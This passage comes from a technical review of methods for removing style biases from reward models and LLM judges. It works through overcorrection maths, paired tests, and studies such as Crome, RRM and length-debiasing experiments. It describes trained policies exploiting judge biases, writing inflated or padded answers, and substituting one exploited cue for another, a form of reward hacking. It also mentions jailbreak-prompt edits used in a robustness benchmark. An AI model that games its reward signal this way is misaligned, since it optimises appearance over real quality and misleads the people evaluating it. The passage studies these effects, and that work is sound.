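If the two sets of verdicts are treated as separate samples, as in the earlier calculation for miscalibration, the Qwen model's drop in accuracy has a standard error of 3.7 points and a 95% margin of about 7 points. None of the three drops comes near that margin. The evidence for a difference between the hinge loss and InfoNCE is no stronger, since the debiasing data's effects under the two differ by about 6 points, with a margin of about 10. The decline in all three judges is suggestive, but it would happen by chance about one time in eight even if debiasing made no difference. The true chance is probably higher, because the judges were tested on the same questions and two of them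 share a base model.

A paired test, which uses only the pairs on which the two judges differ, would be more precise. Let *b* be the number of pairs that the control gets right and the debiased judge gets wrong, and *c* the number for which the reverse is true. With *n* pairs in total, the change in accuracy and its standard error are

$$\Delta = \frac{c-b}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

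For the Qwen reward model, *b* − *c* is 9 on JudgeBench, but Zhou and colleagues do not report *b* and *c* separately. If the two models differed on 51 pairs (*b* = 30, *c* = 21), the 95% interval for the change would run from −6.6 to +1.4 points. A loss of nine pairs would be distinguishable from zero only if the models differed on 21 pairs or fewer, which is unlikely when each gets about 40% of the pairs wrong.

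A small test will miss all but the largest losses in accuracy, so failing to find a significant loss is not evidence that the repair left accuracy intact. The developer should state a tolerable loss in advance, say 2 points, and accept the debiased judge only if the whole interval for the change lies above −2. In the example above, the interval includes both no loss and a loss of 6 points, so the test would not show whether the loss is tolerable.

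By the same formula, if the two judges differ on 15% of pairs and the true change is zero, a test needs about 2,900 pairs to have an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of 2 points. That is more than eight times the size of JudgeBench. RM-Bench has nearly 4,000 comparisons between answers in the same style, but the three from each prompt are too similar to count as fully independent. The developer would also need to repeat the training several times, because a paired test on two finished judges measures only the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

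The existing evidence also comes from small judges. Zhou and colleagues repeated the debiasing on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and found that scores on all four general benchmarks rose with size. But they describe those results only for the debiased judges, so the rise does not show whether larger judges lose less accuracy when debiased.

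## When the judge learns to penalise the cue

Debiasing can also give a judge the opposite bias. A judge is *overcorrected* when it treats a style cue as evidence against an answer, so that turning a paragraph into a list, for example, lowers the score even though the content is the same. Any such penalty is a fault under the zero-effect target, but people do dislike certain cues, so under the human-effect target the judge is wrong only if it penalises them more than people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues use the word more loosely, for a judge whose preference for a cue has dropped below people's, which is how they explain the higher miscalibration for structure and sycophancy.

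### From a bonus to a penalty

A reward model that can detect only one feature shows how this happens. Suppose it adds *w* points to the score of every structured answer and knows nothing else. Call the pairs in the original preference data in which exactly one answer is structured the natural pairs, and let *p* be the share of them that the structured answer wins. For each natural pair, a developer adds *k* one-sided pairs, in which the structured answer always loses. The Bradley–Terry loss per natural pair is then

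$$L(w) = -p\,\ln\sigma(w) - (1-p+k)\,\ln\sigma(-w)$$

The one-sided pairs just add *k* to the structured answer's losses. Setting the derivative to zero gives σ(*w*) = *p*/(1 + *k*), or

$$w^{*} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p+k}$$

In the Skywork pairs, *p* is 0.655, so the bonus is 0.64 when *k* is zero, as before, and disappears when *k* is about 0.31. With one added pair per natural pair, the weight falls to −0.72, and the model gives a structured answer a 33% chance of winning.

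Tie pairs behave differently. If a tie counts as half a win and half a loss, adding *t* tie pairs per natural pair gives

$$w^{*} = \ln\frac{p+t/2}{1-p+t/2}$$

The numerator is larger than the denominator whenever *p* is above one half, so tie pairs can shrink the bonus but never turn it into a penalty. Some training methods use tie pairs for this reason, although the pairs work more slowly (see the table).

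| Added pairs per natural pair | Weight with one-sided pairs | Weight with tie pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| 1 | −0.72 | 0.31 |
| 4 | −1.89 | 0.12 |

Bringing a cue's weight to exactly zero with one-sided pairs takes 2*p* − 1 of them per natural pair, and *p* differs between cues. In the Skywork data, the response with more jargon won only 54.4% of the natural pairs for that cue. Adding 0.31 pairs per natural pair, the amount that neutralises structure, would therefore take the weight for jargon from 0.18 to −0.34. Zhou and colleagues chose the biases for their training examples at random and did not adjust the number of examples for each cue to how strongly it predicts the label, so even a well-chosen overall ratio could overcorrect some cues and undercorrect others.

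The one-feature model exaggerates the danger, because a real judge can also use content to fit the added pairs. Suppose the answer without the cue has better content, and the judge already scores it *a* points higher for that. With one added pair per natural pair, the best weight on the cue is −0.72 if *a* is 0, −0.26 if *a* is 1 and +0.10 if *a* is 2. The more the judge already favours the winning answer for its content, the less it needs to penalise the style to fit the added pairs. The calculation holds *a* fixed, although training would probably increase it.

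The most difficult one-sided pairs are therefore also the most likely to cause overcorrection. When Park and colleagues filtered the OffsetBias pairs for difficulty, they probably removed those in which judges could see the error, so training on the remaining pairs would teach a judge to penalise polish more.

Bharadwaj and colleagues' training on length is the extreme case because it used only one-sided pairs. Without natural pairs to offset them, the one-feature loss keeps falling as the weight becomes more negative, so the weight has no best value. In practice, their reward models stayed far from that extreme, presumably because of differences in content and the light fine-tuning.

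### Why a common test misses it

For most of its cues, JudgeBiasBench can't reveal an overcorrected judge, because the cue is always on the worse answer and a judge that simply penalises the cue gets these pairs right. The table compares accuracy on the original pairs with accuracy on the altered ones, for judges that Zhou and colleagues trained with and without their debiasing data.

| Judge | Without debiasing data: original → altered | With debiasing data: original → altered |
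|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B reward model | 77.0% → 56.9% | 75.5% → 80.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B reward model | 79.8% → 60.0% | 77.2% → 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B generative judge | 73.1% → 64.9% | 72.1% → 77.4% |

If the alterations changed only the style, a judge that ignored style would do about equally well on the original and altered pairs. The judges trained without the debiasing data did much worse on the altered pairs, as expected of judges that reward the cues. The debiased judges did 5.0 to 6.5 points better on the altered pairs than on the originals, which suggests that moving the cue to the worse answer helped them identify that answer.

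BSR counts only the verdicts that go from right to wrong after the alteration. For the debiased Qwen reward model, the reported accuracies and BSR imply that about 280 verdicts changed in that direction and about 430 went from wrong to right. An imbalance that large is very unlikely to be chance. Because BSR leaves out the 430, its fall doesn't show whether the judge learned to ignore the cues or to penalise them.

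Zhou and colleagues take the high accuracy on altered pairs as a sign of robustness. It can also be inferred from the same figures that the judges had started to penalise the cues, but a reasonable alternative is that the altered pairs are easier. Gemini 2.0 Flash may have weakened the worse answer while adding the cue to it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's filtering could also have made the altered pairs easier, because it checked only the altered version of each pair, so pairs whose altered version made the better answer obvious were more likely to survive.

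Results for other judges are some evidence against this alternative. Zhou and colleagues also tested 18 existing judges, and all of them changed more verdicts from right to wrong than from wrong to right. If the altered pairs were much easier, at least the strongest judges would probably have improved, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell by about 2 points. However, these judges may still have favoured the cues enough to cancel out the advantage of an easier test, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

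The gender and race tests could help show whether a judge has learned to penalise the cue, because they put the statement of identity on the better answer. In the training data, GPT-4o put such statements in wrong answers, as it did with the other cues, so a judge that had learned to reject answers containing them would do worse on these tests. The tests make up 624 of the 3,004 pairs for reward models, but Zhou and colleagues give only combined figures for their trained judges. If the judges do penalise identity statements, those 624 pairs lower the combined accuracy, and the gain on the style cues is larger than the table suggests.

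To decide between the two explanations, a developer would put the cue on the better answer too. Suppose a judge gives the better answer a lead of 0.5 for its content. The next table shows the better answer's total lead for three weights on the cue.

| Weight on the cue | Lead when the worse answer has the cue | Lead when the better answer has the cue |
|---|---|---|
| +0.64 (biased) | −0.14, wrong verdict | +1.14, right verdict |
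| 0 (indifferent) | +0.50, right verdict | +0.50, right verdict |
| −0.72 (overcorrected) | +1.22, right verdict | −0.22, wrong verdict |

If the cue appears only on the worse answer, a judge that penalises the cue looks even better than one that ignores it. Testing should therefore also include pairs with the cue on the better answer, because the difference in accuracy between the two sets indicates the direction of the bias. The same model should rewrite both sets, and any filter should apply to both, or one set could again be easier than the other.

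RM-Bench already includes comparisons where the better response has more detail and markdown (the easy ones) and comparisons where the worse response does (the hard ones). An overcorrected judge would do better on the hard comparisons than on the easy ones. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct did, though overcorrection may not be the cause in its case. Reporting the two accuracies separately for the debiased judges would be a simple first check.

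### Reward models that mark down long solutions

Fein and colleagues tested the length cue in a setting where the longer answer was the better one. They used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because a solution can be made much longer without changing its final answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers picked one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184, so length did little to distinguish them. The same model then rewrote the correct solutions to explain each step more fully, which raised their average to 477 words.

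Five reward models scored all three solutions. The table shows how often each one scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Long correct solution | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (OpenAssistant, 2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
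| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 (AllenAI) | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

The old DeBERTa model has a plain length bias. It can't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when their lengths are similar, and when they differ, it usually chooses the longer one. It would look like a good judge of mathematics on a test where the correct answer was always longer.

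The four newer models tend to penalise length instead. The AllenAI model barely prefers the correct solution when that solution is long. Preferring a wrong solution because the right one is wordy fails even the weaker standard that style should matter less than content. A length penalty on its own might be defensible here, since most readers would want fewer than 477 words on a school problem.

An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the longer solutions, so errors in them could also have lowered their scores, but such errors probably don't explain most of the drop. When Fein and colleagues removed a direction associated with verbosity from the AllenAI model's internal activations, its accuracy on long solutions rose to 75.5%, while its accuracy on concise ones barely changed.

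Fein and colleagues attribute the penalty to efforts to remove length bias from the training data of newer models. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. DeBERTa differs from the others in age, architecture and training data, and the experiment included no versions of the newer models trained without those efforts. It also doesn't test fine-tuning on counterfactual pairs in particular.

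The newer models don't penalise length everywhere, either. On RewardBench 2, Fein and colleagues found that the models' scores rose with the length of the answer, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. Those correlations compare answers to different questions, and some questions need long answers. JudgeBiasBench gives more direct evidence, because each of its length tests compares two answers to the same question. The AllenAI model had a BSR of 38.2% on these tests, the highest of the seven reward models that Zhou and colleagues evaluated. It was therefore among the models most easily swayed by long wrong answers there, although it had marked down long correct solutions in mathematics most severely.

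The two results are compatible if the effect of length depends on the kind of question. Extra explanation adds little to a solved arithmetic problem, while a longer answer to an open question often contains more information. A single weight per cue, as in the calculation above, is then too simple. A judge can be overcorrected in one domain and undercorrected in another, and its average bias across the two could still be near zero.

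Bu and colleagues (2025), cited by Fein and colleagues, had already observed in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that existing methods for separating length from quality often overcorrect, with poor results downstream.

### Effects on a policy trained with the judge

A small error in the weight matters more when the judge trains another model. RLHF usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the initial policy, and a number β sets its strength. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use the standard result for the policy that maximises this objective:

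$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here π_ref is the initial policy and *R* is the judge's score. Suppose half of the initial policy's answers are structured, and their content is as good as that of the rest. Training multiplies the odds of a structured answer by *e* to the power of *w*/β. With β at 0.1, a weight of +0.64 raises the share of structured answers to 99.8%, and a weight of −0.72 lowers it to less than 0.1%. Even a leftover weight of 0.05 raises it to 62%. Real training stops short of this optimum but moves in the same direction, so overcorrecting the judge can distort the policy as much as the original bias did, by removing useful lists instead of adding useless ones.

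Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, observed both directions with length. Their judge was a *critic*, a network that predicts how likely a solution is to be correct. They built it on a 4-billion-parameter model and trained it on mathematics problems with checked answers, then froze it and used its score as the reward for further training of a policy. The critic isn't a preference judge, and they corrected it by subtracting a length-dependent amount from its score, without retraining it. But the experiment varies the strength of the length correction and measures what the policy does, which the fine-tuning studies discussed so far don't do.

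The critic was biased against longer solutions. Among solutions to the same problem with the same outcome, length and score had a correlation of −0.43. Li and colleagues trained four policies, each with a different strength of correction. They define this strength as the spread of the correction within a group of solutions, divided by the score gap between correct and incorrect ones. They measured accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, where the initial policy scored 21.2%.

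| Strength of correction | Training steps | Change in response length | Highest accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87 | −35.2% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | 141 | −4.2% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | 220 | +12.8% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | 257 | +33.6% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

The uncorrected reward fell with length, so the policy learned to write shorter solutions, but with the strongest correction it learned to write longer ones. An ordinary reward model that favours length would have the opposite effects, and overcorrecting it would make answers too short.

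The final accuracies are not a fair comparison because the runs had different lengths and there was only one for each strength. The change in response length is more convincing evidence. Response length stayed flat in a comparison run that rewarded verified correct answers, so the reward used in the other runs probably caused the change.

The 56% run used the whole correction that Li and colleagues had estimated from existing solutions. Subtracting it was supposed to remove the effect of length for those solutions, but during training it overcorrected. By the end, 97% of the policy's training responses hit the 5,120-token limit, and a typical response stated its answer about 68 times, up from about two.

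This kind of failure can be missed in an average. Li and colleagues checked a similar correction, the one in their final method, separately on correct and incorrect solutions. It was too weak for correct solutions, whose scores still fell with length (a correlation of −0.26), and too strong for incorrect ones, whose scores now rose with length (+0.22). Response length became stable only when they converted the corrected score into a pass or fail, so that the policy gained nothing from raising a score that already passed. Length then stayed within 13% of its starting value for more than 300 steps.

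Penalising one cue can also change another. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the judge and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in an answer, with four runs per setting. The penalty shortened answers, but the trained model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on the open-ended factual questions of TriviaQA. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU did not change. The penalty caused these changes, since confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels without it.

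These penalties are large. On the original JudgeBiasBench pairs, Zhou and colleagues found that this reward model scored the better answer 9.15 points above the worse one on average. At 4 points per 100 tokens, the penalty for about 230 extra tokens would cancel that difference. The experiment therefore resembles training with a heavily overcorrected judge, and a mild correction might not have the same side effects. One possible reason for the change in confidence is that hedges and qualifications add length.

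Lamparth and colleagues call this outcome *bias substitution*, because removing the reward for one cue led the policy to exploit another. They use "overcorrection" only for cases where the policy gets worse without shifting to another cue, so their term describes the trained policy rather than the judge. They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish successful debiasing from these two failures, even if the true quality of every answer is known. Two judges can agree on every test answer and still disagree about the answers a policy writes once it starts exploiting the judges.

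Testing a cue in both placements is still worthwhile because it can show that a judge penalises the cue on the test pairs, but it can't show how using that judge will change a policy's answers. To find that out, Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the debiased judge to train at least two different policies, or to pick the best of many answers from each, and then measuring the answers' length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness. They surveyed 30 published methods for reducing such biases and found none with enough reported evidence of this kind to show that it had removed a bias without causing another problem.

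## Training for indifference to style and sensitivity to content together

Tie pairs, unlike one-sided pairs, can shrink a style bonus without turning it into a penalty, but they carry no information about which answers are good. Some researchers therefore combine them with content pairs, which differ in a quality such as factual accuracy, so that the judge learns to ignore style and respond to content in one training run.

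### Why neither kind of pair is enough

If Δ is the difference between the two scores in a tie pair, the usual loss is

$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ln\sigma(\Delta) + \ln\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. A judge that gave every answer the same score would therefore have the lowest possible loss on every tie pair and no style bias, but it would be useless. Light training of a working judge won't usually go that far, but nothing in the tie pairs prevents it.

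Content pairs have a different weakness because editing content usually changes the style too. Correcting an explanation often makes it longer. Suppose the judge is a reward model that adds *a* points for the better content and *b* points for the extra length. The corrected answer then scores *a* + *b* higher, and the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as either weight grows, so the judge learns to reward length along with accuracy.

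For each content pair, adding one tie pair that differs only in length limits *b*. The best value of *b* is 0.66 when *a* is 1 and 0.16 when *a* is 3, because the better the judge recognises the content, the less it relies on length to predict the label. This works only if the tie pairs vary the same style features that the content edits changed by accident.

### Recombined answers and paraphrases

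The easiest source of training pairs is the preference data itself. RRM (robust reward model training), which Liu, Xiong and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025, recombines answers across queries. In some of its pairs, one answer responds to the query and the other responds to a different query, and the relevant answer is labeled the winner. In others, neither answer addresses the query, and the pair is labeled a tie. For example, a long recipe and a short recipe are tied as answers to a query about tax law.

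RRM needs no rewriting and no list of style cues, but its new pairs train the judge only on relevance. A judge could fit all of them just by detecting whether an answer is on topic, so they do little to help it choose between two relevant answers when one contains a false fact. The judge has to learn that from the ordinary preference data.

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) instead trained reward models to give an answer and its paraphrase the same score. Unlike RRM's ties, these pairs teach indifference between answers that do address the query. But the paraphrasing model may accidentally change the content. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) also object, in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, that paraphrases lack the variety of styles a judge has to score in practice.

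### How Crome builds its training data

Srivastava and colleagues' own method, Crome (Causally Robust Reward Modeling), combines ties from unrelated queries with edits to content. They started from UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 preference pairs, and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce the new data in four steps:

1. **Name the attributes.** Gemini reads a query with its two answers and lists five attributes that should determine quality for that query, such as accuracy or completeness.
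2. **Edit one attribute at a time.** Gemini improves the rejected answer on one attribute, and the improved version beats the original. It also makes the chosen answer worse on one attribute, and the original beats the worse version. The prompts ask Gemini to leave everything else alone.
3. **Make ties.** Two answers to one query, either original or edited, go with an unrelated query. In one example, two summaries of the themes in a 17th-century comedy accompany a question about the RS232 and RS485 communication standards.
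4. **Filter.** A baseline judge, trained only on the original data, predicts each label. Crome keeps a pair only if the prediction is more than 0.2 from the target, which is 1 for the better answer and 0.5 for a tie.

The filter removes a content pair if the baseline gives the better answer at least an 80% chance of winning, and a tie pair if the baseline gives each answer a 30% to 70% chance. In the remaining ties, the baseline rates one irrelevant answer clearly above the other. Filtering therefore finds pairs that expose the baseline's biases without anyone having to specify those biases. It has the same drawback as Park and colleagues' difficulty filter, which is that mislabelled content pairs are especially likely to remain after filtering.

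Before filtering, the edits amount to about ten times the original data and the ties to about as much as the original. The final training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original. The combined loss is

$$L = -\sum_{\text{original, content}} \ln\sigma(\Delta) \;-\; \lambda\sum_{\text{ties}} \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ln\sigma(\Delta)+\ln\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

In the first sum, Δ is the better answer's score minus the worse one's. λ sets the weight of the ties, and Srivastava and colleagues left it at 1. (Their printed formula has an extra minus sign in front of the tie loss, which would reward unequal scores, but their explanation matches the version above.)

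### Accuracy on RewardBench

Srivastava and colleagues trained two kinds of judge from each of three open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters: an ordinary reward model and a *pairwise* judge, which reads both answers together and predicts which is better. The table shows RewardBench accuracy for the judges based on Gemma-2-9B-IT, averaged over three training runs. "Plain" judges were trained only on the original data.

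| Section | Pairwise: plain | Pairwise: RRM | Pairwise: Crome | Reward model: plain | Reward model: RRM | Reward model: Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% | 97.3% | 97.2% | 96.3% |
| Hard chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% | 91.2% | 94.4% | 95.7% |
| Average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

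In the 2025 version's summary, Crome's gains over RRM are up to 5.4 points on average and 13.2 in safety. The gains calculated from the table are 5.3 and 12.4, the figures that Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026) use in the version published at ICLR. Part of the safety gain comes from RRM doing worse on safety than the plain pairwise judge, which Crome beat by 9.7 points.

Crome's gains are largest in safety and reasoning, but style misleads judges most in hard chat. In hard chat, Crome beat plain training in all six comparisons (three base models, each with two kinds of judge) but beat RRM in only three. Much of the improvement may therefore come from judging content better, which the judges learned from Gemini's edits, rather than from paying less attention to style.

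A test on length is better evidence of debiasing. Srivastava and colleagues selected the 1,105 RewardBench pairs in which the correct answer was at least 20 tokens shorter than the wrong one. The plain pairwise judge got 65.3% of these right, RRM 68.6% and Crome 83.1%. When the gap was at least 100 tokens, Crome still got 83.2% right. Based on the section scores, the plain judge and Crome both probably got somewhat over 90% of the remaining pairs right. Crome therefore improved mainly where length had misled the plain judge, and there is no sign that it penalizes long answers in general.

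On RewardBench 2, Crome was more accurate than plain training on factuality (65.3% against 58.7%), safety (66.7% against 54.9%) and ties (81.9% against 77.9%), but less accurate on mathematics (61.7% against 63.9%) and precise instruction-following (31.9% against 33.8%). The loss on mathematics amounts to about four prompts and the loss on instruction-following to about three, so both could easily be chance. The gain on ties is also only about four prompts.

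### Robustness to edited inputs

reWordBench applies 28 kinds of edit to RewardBench items and measures whether the judge still ranks the answers correctly. Some edits add typos or quotation marks. Others put the comment "# bad" after each line of correct code, or add a jailbreak prompt (text meant to make a model ignore its safety rules) to a harmful request. Because the original data were unpublished, Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark from its description and reported on 23 kinds of edit. Average accuracy was 60.0% for the plain pairwise judge, 64.7% for RRM and 73.1% for Crome.

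Crome beat RRM on 21 of the 23 edits, but the gains varied widely. The average gain was 9.1 points and the median 5.6. Three of the jailbreak prompts and a test that swaps the usual answer formats in arithmetic problems produced gains of 24.5 to 50.7 points, and those four account for nearly three quarters of the total net gain. Crome did 31.1 points worse than RRM when the edit appended the losing code to the winning code and vice versa.

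Crome was also more accurate than RRM on unedited items. Relative to each model's accuracy on those items, Crome's accuracy fell by 19.8% on reWordBench and RRM's fell by 21.5%. By this measure Crome is only slightly more robust than RRM, and most of its lead on reWordBench comes from its higher starting accuracy.

### Effects on the answers a model gives

In best-of-*N* selection, a model writes *N* answers and the judge picks one. Srivastava and colleagues had Gemma-2-9B-IT answer the 2,985 RewardBench prompts, then asked GPT-4 to compare the answers that Crome and RRM picked. With four candidates, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 28.0% of the time and RRM's 14.1%, and the rest were ties. With 32 candidates, the figures were 45.5% and 22.0%. Style also affects GPT-4's judgments, so these results cannot establish whether Crome picked answers for their content.

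On WildGuardTest, a set of safety prompts, harmful requests succeeded 42.1% of the time when the plain judge chose among 32 candidate answers, compared with 41.7% for RRM and 39.4% for Crome. The model refused harmless requests about equally often with each judge. But all three judges made the model less safe as the number of candidates grew. With Crome, the rate was 32.2% when there were only two candidates.

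The group also used the judges to label answers for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward signal. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the policy trained with Crome had a length-adjusted win rate of 59.9%, against 52.4% with the plain judge and 56.2% with RRM. Although Crome had improved greatly on pairs with short correct answers, its policy's answers averaged 3,445 in length, less than 4% shorter than the 3,572 average for the plain judge's policy.

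### What each part of Crome contributes

To separate the effects of the two kinds of pair, Srivastava and colleagues trained pairwise judges with content pairs alone and with several kinds of tie. One kind used paraphrases, the idea behind Wu and colleagues' training. Another used *aligned* answers, in which Gemini rewrote the rejected answer to match the chosen answer's content while keeping the rejected answer's style.

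| Training data added | RewardBench gain over RRM |
|---|---|
| Content pairs only | 3.5 points |
| Content pairs and paraphrase ties | 3.3 points |
| Content pairs and aligned ties | 3.4 points |
| Content pairs, aligned ties and unrelated-query ties | 4.6 points |
| Content pairs and unrelated-query ties | 5.4 points |

Paraphrase and aligned ties made almost no difference to average accuracy on RewardBench, contrary to Srivastava and colleagues' claim that adding any kind of tie improved on training with content pairs alone. Content pairs account for about two thirds of the full method's gain on that benchmark. On reWordBench, aligned ties did best, with a gain of 12.5 points over RRM, so the best kind of tie depends on whether the goal is accuracy on ordinary answers or stability under edits.

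Crome's accuracy also depends on the quality of the model that names and edits the attributes. Replacing Gemini with the open model Gemma-3-27B-IT lowered accuracy from 87.8% to 85.2% on RewardBench and from 73.1% to 67.9% on reWordBench. Crome judges still scored 2.9 and 2.2 points higher on RewardBench than Gemini and Gemma did as judges, so they do more than copy those models' verdicts.

### Whether the named attributes cause quality

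Crome assumes that the true quality of an answer depends only on the query and a small set of *causal attributes*, and that all other attributes are spurious. It also assumes that this relationship would stay the same if the labellers or the models writing the answers changed. In practice, Crome treats the attributes that Gemini lists as the causal ones.

In one published example, a user asks for a table of two potential causes of global warming. The quality attributes for this query, with their importance weights, are accuracy (0.30), completeness (0.25), clarity (0.20), format (0.15) and conciseness (0.10). Format belongs on the list because the user asked for a table. A blanket rule against rewarding structure would get this case wrong, but Crome can treat formatting as part of quality for one query and as decoration for another.

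But if Gemini lists format among the attributes for a query where it doesn't help the reader, Crome will make pairs in which the better-formatted answer wins, which will strengthen the bias it is meant to remove. This is a realistic concern because Soumik found a strong preference for markdown in a later Gemini model. Crome uses further prompts to review the attributes, but the reviewing model may have the same preference.

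Srivastava and colleagues tested the choice of attributes by replacing Gemini's lists with five fixed ones: emoji, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice. RewardBench accuracy was 4.6 points lower with the fixed list. This shows that sensible attributes work better than mostly superficial ones, but not that Gemini's attributes are the true causes of quality, because a list that mixed real causes with a few of Gemini's biases could also do well on RewardBench.

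In support of Crome, Srivastava and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, training on content edits recovers the true weights of the causal attributes with an error that grows only slowly with the number of spurious ones. The proof relies on the stronger assumption that editing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one. Any style bonus would then apply equally to both answers and cancel out, so tie pairs would be unnecessary. Crome includes ties because real edits do change style, which the proof does not cover.

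The ties are also limited because they cover only irrelevant answers. A judge could fit every tie pair perfectly by giving no credit for lists in off-topic answers, yet keep its full bonus for lists in relevant ones. This is consistent with Srivastava and colleagues' explanation that the ties teach that "bullet points should be rewarded only if the content of the answer is relevant". When both answers address the query, a developer needs the judge to be indifferent to lists. The results on short correct answers suggest that Crome's judges learned more than to ignore lists in irrelevant answers, but the content pairs could be responsible for that.

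### Holding length or content fixed

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (AAAI 2026) apply the two-part idea to a single cue, length. They define five length categories, with boundaries at 41, 98, 204 and 377 tokens, and treat answers in the same category as equally long. From 699,000 preference pairs, they sampled 50,000 in which the preferred answer was longer.

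GPT-4o-mini then edited the answers to produce 474,000 *content-fixed* versions, which change the length but keep the meaning, for example by adding or removing filler or repetition. It also produced 471,000 *length-fixed* versions, which keep the length but change the meaning, for example by removing details or replacing facts.

To check the edits, the researchers trained a classifier to detect whether two texts had the same content. About 99% of the edits passed, but this is weak evidence that they worked. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) explain in an extended version that they trained the classifier on these same edits, labelling every content-fixed edit equivalent and every length-fixed edit different. The classifier could therefore have learned to tell the two kinds of edit apart, regardless of whether they preserved the meaning.

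The researchers then looked for pairs in which length had decided the verdict. When a reference judge preferred a long answer *A* to a short answer *B*, they replaced one answer with versions that kept its content but matched the other's length. They classed the pair as biased if more than half of these replacements reversed the verdict, which happened in 47.4% of 49,861 pairs. The reference judge was OpenLLaMA-3B, a general language model, and the researchers don't mention training it to judge before this step, so the share may differ for a trained reward model.

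Each biased case gives two kinds of training pair. Let *A*′ be *A* rewritten to the length of *B*, and *A*″ a version of *A* with the same length but altered content. The judge learns to prefer *B* to *A*′ and *A* to *A*″. Kim and colleagues made 412,286 such pairs and left out ties, even though *A* and *A*′ would form a natural tie. The label for *B* and *A*′ is questionable because the original label favoured *A*, and the reversal could mean that shortening removed something valuable.

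They fine-tuned an existing reward model with 3 billion parameters on these pairs, once with LoRA and once by updating all its weights. The last row of the table covers votes from Chatbot Arena in which people preferred a much shorter answer.

| Test | Accuracy from guessing | Original model | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 50% | 48.6% | 49.7% | 50.6% |
| RewardBench, chat | 50% | 71.8% | 73.2% | 49.1% |
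| RewardBench 2, factuality | 25% | 36.4% | 36.1% | 46.1% |
| RewardBench 2, mathematics | 25% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 24.4% |
| Shorter answer preferred | 50% | 24.9% | 24.8% | 49.3% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning reduced length bias without compromising general performance. Their figures support the claim about length bias better than the claim about general performance. The original model did no better than guessing on RewardBench overall, so it had little general performance to lose, and it lost the above-chance accuracy it had in chat. After full fine-tuning, its accuracy was between 49% and 53% in all four sections. This is close to the failure described at the start, a judge indifferent to nearly everything, although the gain in factuality is well beyond sampling error and shows that the model learned something from the content edits.

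The reported average on RewardBench 2 rises from 25.0% to 27.6%. But the original model's five section scores average 29.3%, so accuracy fell slightly.

LoRA may have failed because a length bonus cancels out when both answers in a pair have the same length, so training on such pairs does not directly change the bonus. These pairs can keep a new judge from learning a length bias, but they are poorly suited to removing one it already has. Full fine-tuning probably succeeded by overwriting much of what the model had learned, including its skill in chat. Kim and colleagues instead attribute the difference between the two methods to the limits of updating only part of the model.

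They also trained policies with the original and the debiased judges, starting from the same model. On AlpacaEval, with Llama-2-7B-chat as the comparison model, the policy trained with the original judge had a length-adjusted win rate of 19.0%, while those trained with two debiased judges had 36% to 37%. The unadjusted win rate rose only from 28.5% to between 30.7% and 32.6%. All the win rates were lower when the evaluation was repeated with two Llama 3 models, but the policies trained with debiased judges still had higher rates than the one trained with the original judge.

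The answer lengths suggest that the debiased judges weren't neutral about length. Answers averaged 2,061 in length before this training and 2,048 after training with the original judge, but only about 1,100 after training with the debiased judges. Training with a judge indifferent to length would be unlikely to halve it. The shorter answers may have been better in other ways, but a length penalty would also produce this change.

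### What a developer must know in advance

These designs differ in how much someone has to specify before training starts.

| Design | Specified in advance | How the judge learns indifference | How it learns about content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | The style cue (length) | Both answers have similar lengths | Altered content at a fixed length |
| Crome | Quality attributes for each query | Ties under unrelated queries | Edits to one attribute at a time |
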